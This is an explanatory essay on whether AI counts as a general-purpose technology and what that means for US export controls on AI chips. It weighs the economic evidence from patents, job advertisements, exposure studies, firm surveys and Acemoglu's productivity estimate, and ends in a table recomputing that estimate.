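# Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology and the strategic case for controlling its hardware

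## The argument and its terms

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule that requires a government licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The rule extends a US policy, begun in October 2022, of keeping AI hardware from China. A common defence of that policy starts from the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology.

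The claim is that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning a technology that most sectors of the economy use, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention possible in those sectors. Electricity is the standard example. Power stations began to sell current in the 1880s, mostly for lighting. Over the next half-century, current became cheaper and reached factories, railways and homes, and inventors took up projects that were impractical without it, such as the domestic refrigerator. Better electric motors gave engineers a reason to redesign the machine tools they drove, and better machine tools raised the demand for motors. Economists call this two-way effect innovational complementarity. Because of it, a general-purpose technology can matter far more than the size of the industry that sells it would suggest, and a government may care a good deal about which countries have it.

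Many writers on policy put AI in this class or above it. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from a British research institute, calls AI "arguably the most consequential technology of our time". From there to a ban on selling chips is a long way, and the argument covers it with five premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology of the first rank.
2. A lead in AI becomes economic and military power.
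3. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, depend on compute, the computing power that trains and runs them.
4. One state, with its allies, can withhold compute from another.
5. Withholding compute costs the rival more than it costs the state that withholds it.

If all five claims hold, a state has a strong reason to restrict its rival's access to chips. A reader can accept four of them and still reject the policy. Each claim also calls for different evidence and expertise. An economist who measures productivity, for example, has no special knowledge of chip smuggling.

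### What would test the premises

The economic statistics relevant to whether AI is a general-purpose technology cover how many firms in how many sectors use AI in their ordinary work, whether models keep getting better and cheaper, and whether research in other fields speeds up where researchers use them. The phrase "of the first rank" adds a claim about size, which economists test by estimating AI's effect on total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital).

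The claim that a technological lead brings national power is harder to test, since nobody can run the experiment. Historians can ask which states gained most from steam or electricity, and whether those states had invented them. Military analysts can study what AI has changed in actual wars and exercises. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the government wrote the first chip controls, firmly supports the controls but leaves this premise partly open. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he writes that being first to a discovery is no longer enough if other countries deploy it faster. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's influence on geopolitics depends on whether models keep improving predictably as developers add computing power and data. If they do, AI that surpasses people in every field could be only a few years off, and even a short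 lead might then matter a great deal.

Judging whether frontier models depend on compute requires some knowledge of how developers make them. Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network text or other data, and a program measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of fragments of text. Running the model to answer a request, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights.

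Training a model takes more compute per token (a word or part of one) than running it. By a common approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running takes two. Suppose a model has one trillion weights, uses all of them for every token, and trains on 17 trillion tokens. Training then takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ operations. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁵, so the training run uses as much compute as some 50 billion answers. A service giving a billion answers a day would use that much in fifty days. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went into running models. A country short of compute may therefore be unable to train a frontier model, or it may train one and be unable to run it at the scale its economy needs.

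Developers gather evidence on this premise when they train a series of models with increasing compute and measure how performance rises. Sastry and colleagues report that general performance improves predictably. Algorithms that reach the same performance with far less compute would count against the premise, as would developers who keep up with few chips. Sastry and colleagues also note that some specialised systems do impressive work with much less compute than frontier models need, so the premise applies to frontier models and not to every useful AI system.

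Compute comes from AI chips, so whether a state can withhold it depends on what happens to the chips. An ordinary processor handles many kinds of instructions, a few at a time. An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to do thousands of multiplications and additions at once, because most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Stacked memory beside the processor feeds it the data. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that peak in practice, one H100 would need about 7,900 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 of them would need 29 days. Using 100,000 chips is realistic, since *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies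 (CSIS) in Washington, gives that number as the approximate size of the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis.

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. A chip with half the speed counts as half. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. But many of the Chinese processors were weaker chips, among them the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits then in force. An H20 has roughly 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed, so a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100-equivalents, and the gap in capacity was wider than the gap in chips. One flaw in the unit is that it usually rates chips by arithmetic speed alone. The speed at which a chip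 can run a model often also depends on how fast its memory delivers the weights, and the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's.

Governments can withhold chips through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to listed places or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces most of these laws. Sellers apply for a licence, which officials can grant or refuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide version of this system, in which officials would consider the chip's specifications, the buyer's identity, the intended use and the number of chips.

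Whether a licence is granted also depends partly on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve, while case-by-case review has no such default. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain sales to China of the H200, a later Nvidia chip, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200 still needed a licence. A "controlled" chip is therefore not necessarily "banned", since it can be sold lawfully with a licence.

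According to Sastry and colleagues, withholding compute looks feasible because chips are physical objects that officials can count and track, and because a few companies dominate key steps in making them. Algorithms and trained models are harder to withhold because anyone who obtains one can copy it. Trade records, smuggling prosecutions and estimates of the computing capacity the rival uses can show how well withholding chips works in practice, provided the estimates include chips it makes at home and those it rents abroad. Harithas argues that national totals may be the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. Harithas thought China could probably match the largest American clusters of the time, but not the clusters of millions of chips that training might require by 2030.

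Judging whether the controls hurt the rival more than the country imposing them and its allies requires evidence about both sides. The rival's developers face delay and expense. Chip companies lose sales and the research those sales would have funded, the rival may retaliate, and the policy causes trouble for allies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that each change of course in Washington upsets industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. The hardest effect to estimate is how much a ban pushes the rival to build its own chip industry, and the estimate depends on the period considered. According to the International Center for Law and Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the controls could give the United States a strategic advantage if transformative AI arrives within two or three years. If it takes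 a decade or more, China will probably have learned to make the chips by then.

### Three aims behind one policy

Supporters of the controls have different aims, sometimes in the same speech. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described computing technologies as sources of economic growth and military modernisation, and wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) report that US officials directed the October 2022 controls at China's military, its surveillance systems and its broader economy. It helps to separate three aims.

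Keeping a lead over a rival is a relative aim. Success means a wide gap between the two countries in the quality of their AI models or in their economic use of them, however fast both are advancing.

Denying military uses is a narrower aim, and one would judge it by what the rival's armed forces cannot do. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes Sullivan's hope that export controls might over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". The November 2026 rule names weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage among its concerns. This narrow aim has still led to broad controls. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains that before 2022 US companies complied with a ban on sales to military users, but resellers inside China passed the chips to the military anyway, so the government extended the ban to the whole country. Sastry and colleagues warn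 that controls on large quantities of chips would miss specialised military AI that can run on small amounts of compute.

Slowing or supervising dangerous AI is a different aim, because the danger may come from a model trained in any country, including one's own. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a government needs largely the same means of monitoring chips whether it wants to slow, steer or halt AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats existing chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime that governments could extend to reward safe development.

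A measure can serve one of these aims and fail another, and the November 2026 rule is an example. It requires licences for chips going to five countries where officials see a high risk of smuggling to China, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if certain reports are filed. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to preserve an American lead, since it lets American companies keep building data centres abroad. But it also leaves out many of the developers most likely to train a dangerous frontier model.

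Some supporters reply that a lead is a means to safety, because the country in front has room to slow down and a rival that expects to lose the race has a reason to negotiate. That may be right, but only if the leader uses its lead to be cautious, and none of the five premises implies that it will. *The Closing Window* gives a reason to doubt it: a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. Lasting restraint would probably need international verification.

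The aims also depend on different premises. The case for keeping a lead needs all five. Denying chips to an army could make sense even if AI were not a general-purpose technology, provided that the weapons in question need a lot of compute. Supervision depends mainly on the premises that frontier models need compute and that governments can withhold it, and those premises would have to hold domestically.

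### Who is on which side

Sullivan is among the best-known advocates of the controls, as is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. Quartz reports that Amodei counts the controls among several measures meant to gain time. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) quotes a statement in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes".

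The same article quotes Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, who says that Nvidia and Jensen Huang, who resigned as its chief executive that month, were "key drivers" of the case for selling to China. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the sales, but the controls also have critics outside the industry, including contributors to the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will strengthen its own chip industry. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defends looser controls on the ground that AI progress had reached a plateau, a judgement made in February that results in the following months put out of date.

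Several critics reject only part of the policy. In *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, opposes sweeping bans on chips but supports restrictions on the machines that make them. Helen Toner leads the research centre whose analysis influenced the original controls. She told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the strategy had become muddled.

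## Testing whether AI is a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995). It has three criteria: wide use, continuing improvement, and innovational complementarities between the technology and the sectors that use it. The third is the hardest to show. Screws, for example, meet the first two, since they are used in almost every machine and have improved over time, but better screws rarely lead engineers to invent anything new.

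### Why each side invests too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also built a mathematical model of how such a technology develops. One sector invents and sells it. Many other sectors buy it and can invest in their own inventions that use it, as a hospital might reorganise how its doctors read scans once software can read them too. Each side pays for its own work, but part of the gain goes to the other.

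In an example with made-up numbers, let *z* be the improvement an AI developer makes to its model, and *t* the innovation that one industry does using the model. Together they are worth 6*z* + 6*t* + *zt*. The term *zt* represents their complementarity, because a better model makes each unit of the industry's innovation worth more, and vice versa. The developer pays *z*² and the industry pays *t*². A single owner of both would maximize value minus costs by setting *z* and *t* to 6. The value would then be 108 and the costs 72, for a net gain of 36.

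If the developer and the industry have separate owners, and the price of the model splits the value evenly, the developer still pays the whole cost of improving the model but gets only half the return. It would therefore cut *z* from 6 to 3 even if the industry kept *t* at 6. But the industry also gets only half the return, and it now has a worse model to work with, so it cuts *t* to 2.25. The developer then gains less from improving the model and cuts *z* again, and both *z* and *t* eventually settle at 2. The net gain falls from 36 to 20.

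Changing the split does not solve the problem, because the developer and the industry cannot both receive 100 per cent of the value. If the developer took all of it, the industry would invest nothing, the developer would stop at 3, and the net gain would be 9. Stronger patents for the developer could therefore make the problem worse.

A further loss arises when many industries use the technology. When a bank finds a good use for AI, it enlarges the developer's market, the developer improves the model, and hospitals benefit. Nobody pays the bank for the hospitals' gain, so the bank doesn't take it into account.

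One remedy is a large buyer that commits early. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, gives semiconductors as an example. As late as 1960, defence purchases made up almost 80 per cent of US semiconductor sales, and this demand pushed manufacturers to improve their designs and production well before most civilian industries had a use for the chips.

The model explains why the gains from a general-purpose technology can come late and why a government might want to speed them up. It does not help identify which technologies qualify, because it assumes the complementarity that an economist would have to find in the data.

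AI's failure so far to produce a surge in productivity would be weak evidence against its being a general-purpose technology. Several early theorists predicted that productivity would first slow and then surge when such a technology arrived. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, trace this prediction to unrealistic assumptions, for example that an economy has only one general-purpose technology at a time. The history of electricity supports their criticism. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the spread of electric power through factories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general boost to productivity, with gains that varied widely between countries.

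### Why electricity passes and nuclear power fails

Bekar and his co-authors would rather identify a general-purpose technology by what it is like and what it makes possible. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar set out a historical definition in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005), and their later review lists six characteristics:

1. The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies.
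2. It enables many inventions that would otherwise be impossible or uneconomic.
3. Some of those inventions change the structure of the economy, and often society and politics.
4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has many uses, or one use that most of the economy needs.
6. It starts out crude and grows more complex.

This is stricter than the 1995 criteria because it rules out anything with a close substitute, but looser because it admits technologies with a single broad use, such as railways.

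Electricity meets all six criteria. Generators, transformers and transmission lines developed together. In a steam-powered factory, the machines that needed the most power had to stand near a central drive shaft. With a motor on each machine, engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped lead to Ford's assembly line, the family car and the suburb. To show that electricity has no close substitutes, Bekar and colleagues suggest imagining the modern economy without it. Fast mail and semaphore could replace some uses of the telephone, but nothing could replace electric current in a computer. Electricity was also crude at first. People had studied it for about two centuries before the telegraph gave it a practical use.

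Nuclear power had a cluster of supporting technologies and transformed warfare, but it fails the test because it has close substitutes. A nuclear power station produces electricity, which coal, gas and falling water also supply, and the many inventions that use its electricity would work with electricity from any source. According to Ruttan, American utilities assumed that a reactor was "just another way to boil water". Only a few uses have no substitute, such as powering a submarine that stays under water for months. Nuclear power also did badly on improvement. US companies had stopped experimenting with reactor designs by the mid-1960s, and concerns about safety, health and the environment had halted its expansion by the end of the 1970s.

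Ruttan nevertheless counts nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, alongside computers and the internet, which supports the common objection that economists apply the label too easily. Another example is nanotechnology, which Bekar and colleagues treat as an emerging general-purpose technology. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, instead group it with blockchain and the internet of things as candidates that have so far proved limited. All six writers work for Google or its parent company, and they are optimistic that AI will do better. In a 2018 talk, *What Can Machine Learning Do?*, Brynjolfsson already called it "clear" that machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, belonged with steam and electricity, although hardly any firms had yet built their work around it.

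The length of the list of general-purpose technologies matters for the strategic argument. Some scholars count only steam, electricity and perhaps information technology. Bekar and colleagues also include the laser and the three-masted sailing ship, and *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs* takes it as established that several such technologies are usually in use at once. If AI qualifies only for the longer list, that is weak support for the premise that AI is of the first rank, because the list includes technologies such as the laser that few people would base a foreign policy on.

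The historical definition's rule about substitutes poses a particular problem for AI, because people can do most of what a language model does, though more slowly and at greater cost. But Bekar and colleagues accept that much of what the sailing ship enabled was technically possible without it, but uneconomic. By that standard, it counts in AI's favour that it can do work nobody would pay a person to do, such as reading every document a company has produced.

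### Patents and papers

There is direct evidence that AI continues to improve. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that matched the one behind the first version of ChatGPT on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Few technologies have improved so fast by any measure, though scores on set tasks are not the same as usefulness at work.

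Innovational complementarity is much harder to observe, so economists have often turned to patents. A patent cites earlier patents, so citations from many fields suggest that a technology contributes to invention in those fields. A common index of generality is one minus the sum of the squares of each field's share of the citations. The index is 0 if all the citations come from one field and 0.75 if they come equally from four.

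In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They looked at which patents from 1976 to 2002 cited patents from the 1920s, and found that the 1920s electrical patents scored lower on generality than the chemical ones. They concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions.

More likely, the measure was wrong. As Bekar and colleagues reply, the inventor of a new washing machine does not cite the patents behind the electricity supply, and many of the changes in factory layout that electric motors made possible were never patented. They also argue that evidence can establish that something is a general-purpose technology but can hardly ever refute it, because later research may find what earlier research missed. They concede that the claim becomes dubious if nobody can find the six characteristics. That standard is still too forgiving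 for a premise in a policy argument, because a government needs a test that AI could fail.

Another problem with patent counts is deciding which patents count as AI. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of identifying AI patents among those the United States granted from 1990 to 2019. A keyword search found about 67,000, while the US patent office's machine-learning method found about 595,000. Of the patents that at least one method identified, all four identified 1.36 per cent. Two methods showed growth in AI patents speeding up in recent years, and the other two showed it slowing.

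All four sets of patents showed growth, generality and complementarity to some degree, which is reassuring given how differently the sets were defined. But Hötte and colleagues found similar trends in other technologies that economists had proposed as general-purpose. The measures therefore distinguish AI patents from the average patent much better than they distinguish AI from the other candidates.

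Scientific papers appear sooner than patents and cover work that nobody patents. In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) searched roughly 130,000 computer-science papers posted online for those on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They identified these papers with a program that groups words occurring together. Deep learning's share rose from 3 per cent before 2012 to 15 per cent afterwards, and it rose in almost every branch of computer science. In most branches, deep-learning papers were also more likely than others to be among the most cited quarter.

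That is good evidence that a technique spread quickly among computer scientists, but weak evidence of generality, because Klinger and colleagues tested for diffusion only within computer science, and computer vision is closer to robotics than computer science is to farming. Citations may also reflect fashion, as Klinger and colleagues partly concede when they describe the impact as "at least attracting attention".

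The difficulty of counting AI patents raises a more basic objection, that "AI" is a name for many different technologies. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021) argue in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* that AI's spread is particularly hard to measure because AI is a mixture of technological fields without precise boundaries and developers can embed it in almost any other technology. They think the general-purpose framework does not suit AI.

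Bekar and colleagues, writing about electricity, have a reasonable answer. Electricity involved many inventions, including the dynamo, the transformer and the transmission line. All were parts of a growing body of knowledge about how to generate and deliver current, and arguments over which was the "real" technology were unproductive. One can treat AI the same way if its parts do develop and work together. The objection still applies to loose uses of the word "AI". A finding about factory robots or credit scoring, for example, is not evidence about the frontier models that chip controls are meant to affect.

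### Job advertisements

Employers advertise for skills before the results appear in patents, so job advertisements may be an early sign of a general-purpose technology. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, 2022) analysed 202 million US job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019. They compared 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging at some point since 1995, including machine learning, blockchain, 3D printing and quantum computing.

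They used four measures. To judge how widely firms used a technology, they calculated how evenly the job advertisements that mentioned it were spread across industries. To judge whether the technology was still improving, they counted how many of those advertisements were for research jobs and calculated what share of the total these made up. To judge whether it prompted innovation elsewhere, they calculated how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries.

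In 2019 machine learning ranked first in the number of research jobs and in how widely those jobs were spread across industries. It ranked about fifth in the spread of all jobs, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and an approach to software design. Among the four technologies with the most job advertisements, only machine learning had more than a tenth of its advertisements in research. Blockchain, 3D printing and nanotechnology looked unlikely to qualify as general-purpose technologies in their current form, so the test can exclude fashionable technologies.

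The job advertisements are also relevant to the objection that "AI" is many technologies. More than half of those that listed natural language processing, the handling of human language by computer, also listed machine learning, as did 36 per cent of those that listed data science. Robotics overlapped with machine learning much less. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the likely general-purpose technology is a cluster that includes machine learning, data science and the handling of very large data sets.

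However, a job advertisement does not show that anyone was hired, and some employers list a skill to look modern. The method also ranks technologies without setting a threshold for what counts as general-purpose, so a technology could come first only because the others were weak. Goldfarb and colleagues checked their measures against patents, which are also poor evidence, although their patent method does not rely on the citation counts that gave the wrong result for electricity.

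The result also depends on hindsight. Machine learning would not have stood out in the data for 2010 alone, because few firms were using it yet. Bekar and colleagues make the same point about the electronic computer, which was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one by 1990, with no definite moment of change. An economist who waits for certainty will be too late to advise anyone. But the advertisements in this study end three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the technology that ranked highest has since spread very widely. Few of the other measures have been comparably tested against later events.

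### Exposure and use

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, examined which kinds of work language models might change. The title refers to both generative pre-trained transformers and general-purpose technologies. The researchers took a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks, and had both people and GPT-4 rate every task. They counted a task as "exposed" if access to a language model could cut the time it took by at least half with no loss of quality.

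"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and about 19 per cent had at least half. With a language model alone, workers could do some 15 per cent of all tasks much faster. With software built around the model, the share would rise to between 47 and 56 per cent.

The study's most informative result is the jump from 15 per cent to about half, which estimates how much of the technology's usefulness depends on further invention by those who apply it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg meant this dependence by complementarity. But the estimate rests on raters' guesses about software that often did not exist, in occupations the raters mostly had not practised. Most of the study's authors also worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4. Other estimates vary with the definition. Ben-Ishai and colleagues report one in which AI could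 automate a quarter of US work tasks, including 46 per cent in administrative jobs and 44 per cent in legal ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that exposure to AI does not amount to use of it. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of products, the adoption of those products by individuals and firms, and the slower restructuring of organisations to suit them. Fast progress in methods does not necessarily speed up the other stages. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), but this use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

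Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean they think its effects will be minor. They expect it to transform the economy over decades. They therefore accept something close to the first premise but reject the urgency that often comes with it. Whether a short delay in a rival's access to AI matters much depends partly on who is right about the speed, which has to be judged from the evidence on growth and national power.

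Surveys of firms measure use directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The US Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they used AI to produce goods or services, and by the autumn of 2025 about 10 per cent did. The bureau then broadened the question to AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to around 17 per cent, reaching about 18 per cent at the start of 2026. Much of the rise from 10 to 18 per cent came from the new wording.

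European figures are similar. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The share was 55 per cent among large firms and over 60 per cent in information and communication. The consultancy McKinsey reported in the same year that 88 per cent of the organisations in its survey used AI regularly in at least one function. Many of its roughly 2,000 respondents came from very large companies, so its figure describes a different population.

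All these surveys count a firm that occasionally drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Records of what people do with the models help a little. Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), matched millions of conversations with the company's models to occupational tasks. They found some use for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 per cent of occupations, but 37 per cent of the conversations concerned computing and mathematical work. Anthropic's customers include a great many programmers and do not represent the whole economy, but the results fit the surveys' pattern of broad and still mostly shallow use.

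Electricity looked roughly like that when it lit factories that still ran on steam. A technology that was going to remain a convenience would look the same, so the surveys cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

### A method of invention

Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argued in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018) that deep learning may be both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention". They took the phrase from Zvi Griliches, who studied the spread of hybrid corn in the 1950s. Hybrid corn was a way of breeding a suitable variety for each locality, so one invention led to many others. A method of invention that worked in most sciences would be much more important than hybrid corn, which was useful only in farming.

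Cockburn, Henderson and Stern based their case largely on publications and patents, which showed learning methods spreading beyond computer science. According to Hötte and colleagues' summary of the evidence, most patents that refer to these methods have come from other fields for about a decade. Job advertisements also support the case, because the share of machine-learning jobs that were in research stayed roughly flat from 2010 to 2019 while the total number of jobs grew greatly. Goldfarb and colleagues note that many of these researchers may be using machine learning without improving it, as biologists use microscopes, and they consider this a weakness of their measure of improvement. But such use supports the claim that machine learning is a method of invention.

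A broader test came in January 2026, when Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* in *Nature*. They analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders more than a year earlier. AI use was also associated with a 4.6 per cent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied.

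The gap in output is too large to dismiss, but AI may not have caused all of it. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably take up new tools first and would have published more anyway. The narrowing of topics counts against the strong claim that AI is a general method of invention, since such a method ought to open up new fields. It suggests that scientists have tended to use AI where data are already plentiful.

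Mathematics gives clearer evidence because a computer can check a proof. In January 2026, a model from OpenAI and a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic solved a problem about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with little human help. AI systems proved much harder theorems later that year. These results leave little doubt that AI can do original work in mathematics.

It is less clear how far the results in mathematics carry over to other sectors. A mathematical proof is a finished product, and checking it can take minutes. A chemist with a promising molecule still has to make it, and a drug company has to run trials that last for years. Where experiments limit the pace of work, generating ideas faster will raise the rate of invention by less than the mathematical results suggest.

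### A scorecard

The table adds two rows to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria, one from the historical definition and one for the claim about invention. It does not rank AI among general-purpose technologies because none of these measures captures the size of the economic gain.

| Criterion | Best evidence | Main weakness | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in many sectors | Official surveys, with about one firm in five using AI in the United States and the European Union | Light and heavy use count the same | Met in breadth, not yet in depth |
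| Continuing improvement | Falling prices and longer tasks | Set tasks differ from real work | Clearly met |
| Innovational complementarities | Spread of research jobs in Goldfarb and colleagues; the gain from added software in Eloundou and colleagues | Advertisements and ratings are indirect evidence | Probably met |
| No close substitutes | Work that would be uneconomic for people to do | People can do much of the rest | Unsettled |
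| Method of invention | Computer-checked proofs; the output of scientists who use AI | Self-selection, narrower topics, slow experiments | Met in mathematics, likely in some sciences, open elsewhere |

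## Estimating how large the gains are and when they come

A general-purpose technology can take decades to add much to a country's output. The case for chip controls depends as much on when the gains from AI come as on how large they are, because a restriction works only until the rival finds other supplies or learns to make the chips itself.

Princeton (2026), a summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, contrasts Dario Amodei's projection of 10 to 20 per cent growth a year with Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.5 per cent in total over a decade. A rival delayed by a few years would lose very little if Acemoglu is right, but the same delay could change which country has the larger economy if Amodei is right.

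### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, set out his estimate that year in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. The paper uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small fall in the cost of an activity raises total factor productivity by the activity's share of the economy times the proportional cost saving. If deliveries make up 2 per cent of the economy and their cost falls by 10 per cent, the same labour and capital produce about 0.2 per cent more.

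The calculation for AI has four inputs:

1. AI could help with 19.9 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance. This comes from the exposure ratings in "GPTs are GPTs".
2. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues.
3. AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of each task. This is the average of two experiments, one in which professionals wrote documents about 40 per cent faster and one in which call-centre workers resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour.
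4. Labour makes up 57 per cent of the cost of the exposed tasks. The rest is capital, on which the calculation assumes no saving.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6 per cent, the share of the economy that AI affects. Multiplying the other two gives 15.4 per cent, the fall in costs in that share. The product of these two figures is a gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years. The published version has 0.66 per cent, which implies a slightly smaller cost saving of 14.4 per cent. A gain of this size would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade in an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one.

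Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because both experiments used tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to judge, and AI will probably save less on work that depends on context. Allowing for that reduced the estimate in the first version of the paper from 0.71 to 0.55 per cent. He still gave 0.55 per cent in a June 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that in October he conceded that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that firms were slow to use them in production.

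The 23 per cent is the weakest input because it comes from computer vision, which often requires a firm to have dedicated cameras, data and engineers, while a firm can start using a language model by paying for a subscription. The 27 per cent mixes a fall in time with a rise in output, but converting both to time saved would lower it only to 26 per cent.

A more serious objection, made in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, is that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important channels. The calculation counts savings on tasks that people already do, but not gains from new products or faster research, which are the main reason to care whether a technology is general-purpose. Acemoglu partly agrees about new tasks, which he told Lichtenberg were the real way for AI to complement workers. He also said that huge gains from automation would require "something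 close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

### Recomputing it for 2026

Small changes to the inputs change the estimate a good deal. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and reached a very different result.

A generous updated estimate of exposure is 50 per cent, near the middle of the range "GPTs are GPTs" gives for models with additional software built around them. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also treats exposure more broadly than Acemoglu does.

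*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides newer evidence on the time saved per task. In its experiment, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Participants were paid a fixed base rate per task, and those with a model earned 81 per cent more base pay per minute, which corresponds to about 45 per cent less time per task.

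Nobody has measured the share of tasks worth automating with current models, so the table uses 100 per cent as an upper limit.

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Updated value | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 19.9% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | up to 100% | up to 3.1% |
| Labour cost saved per task | 27% | 45% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 0.7% (no change) |
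| All inputs together | | | up to 12.8% |

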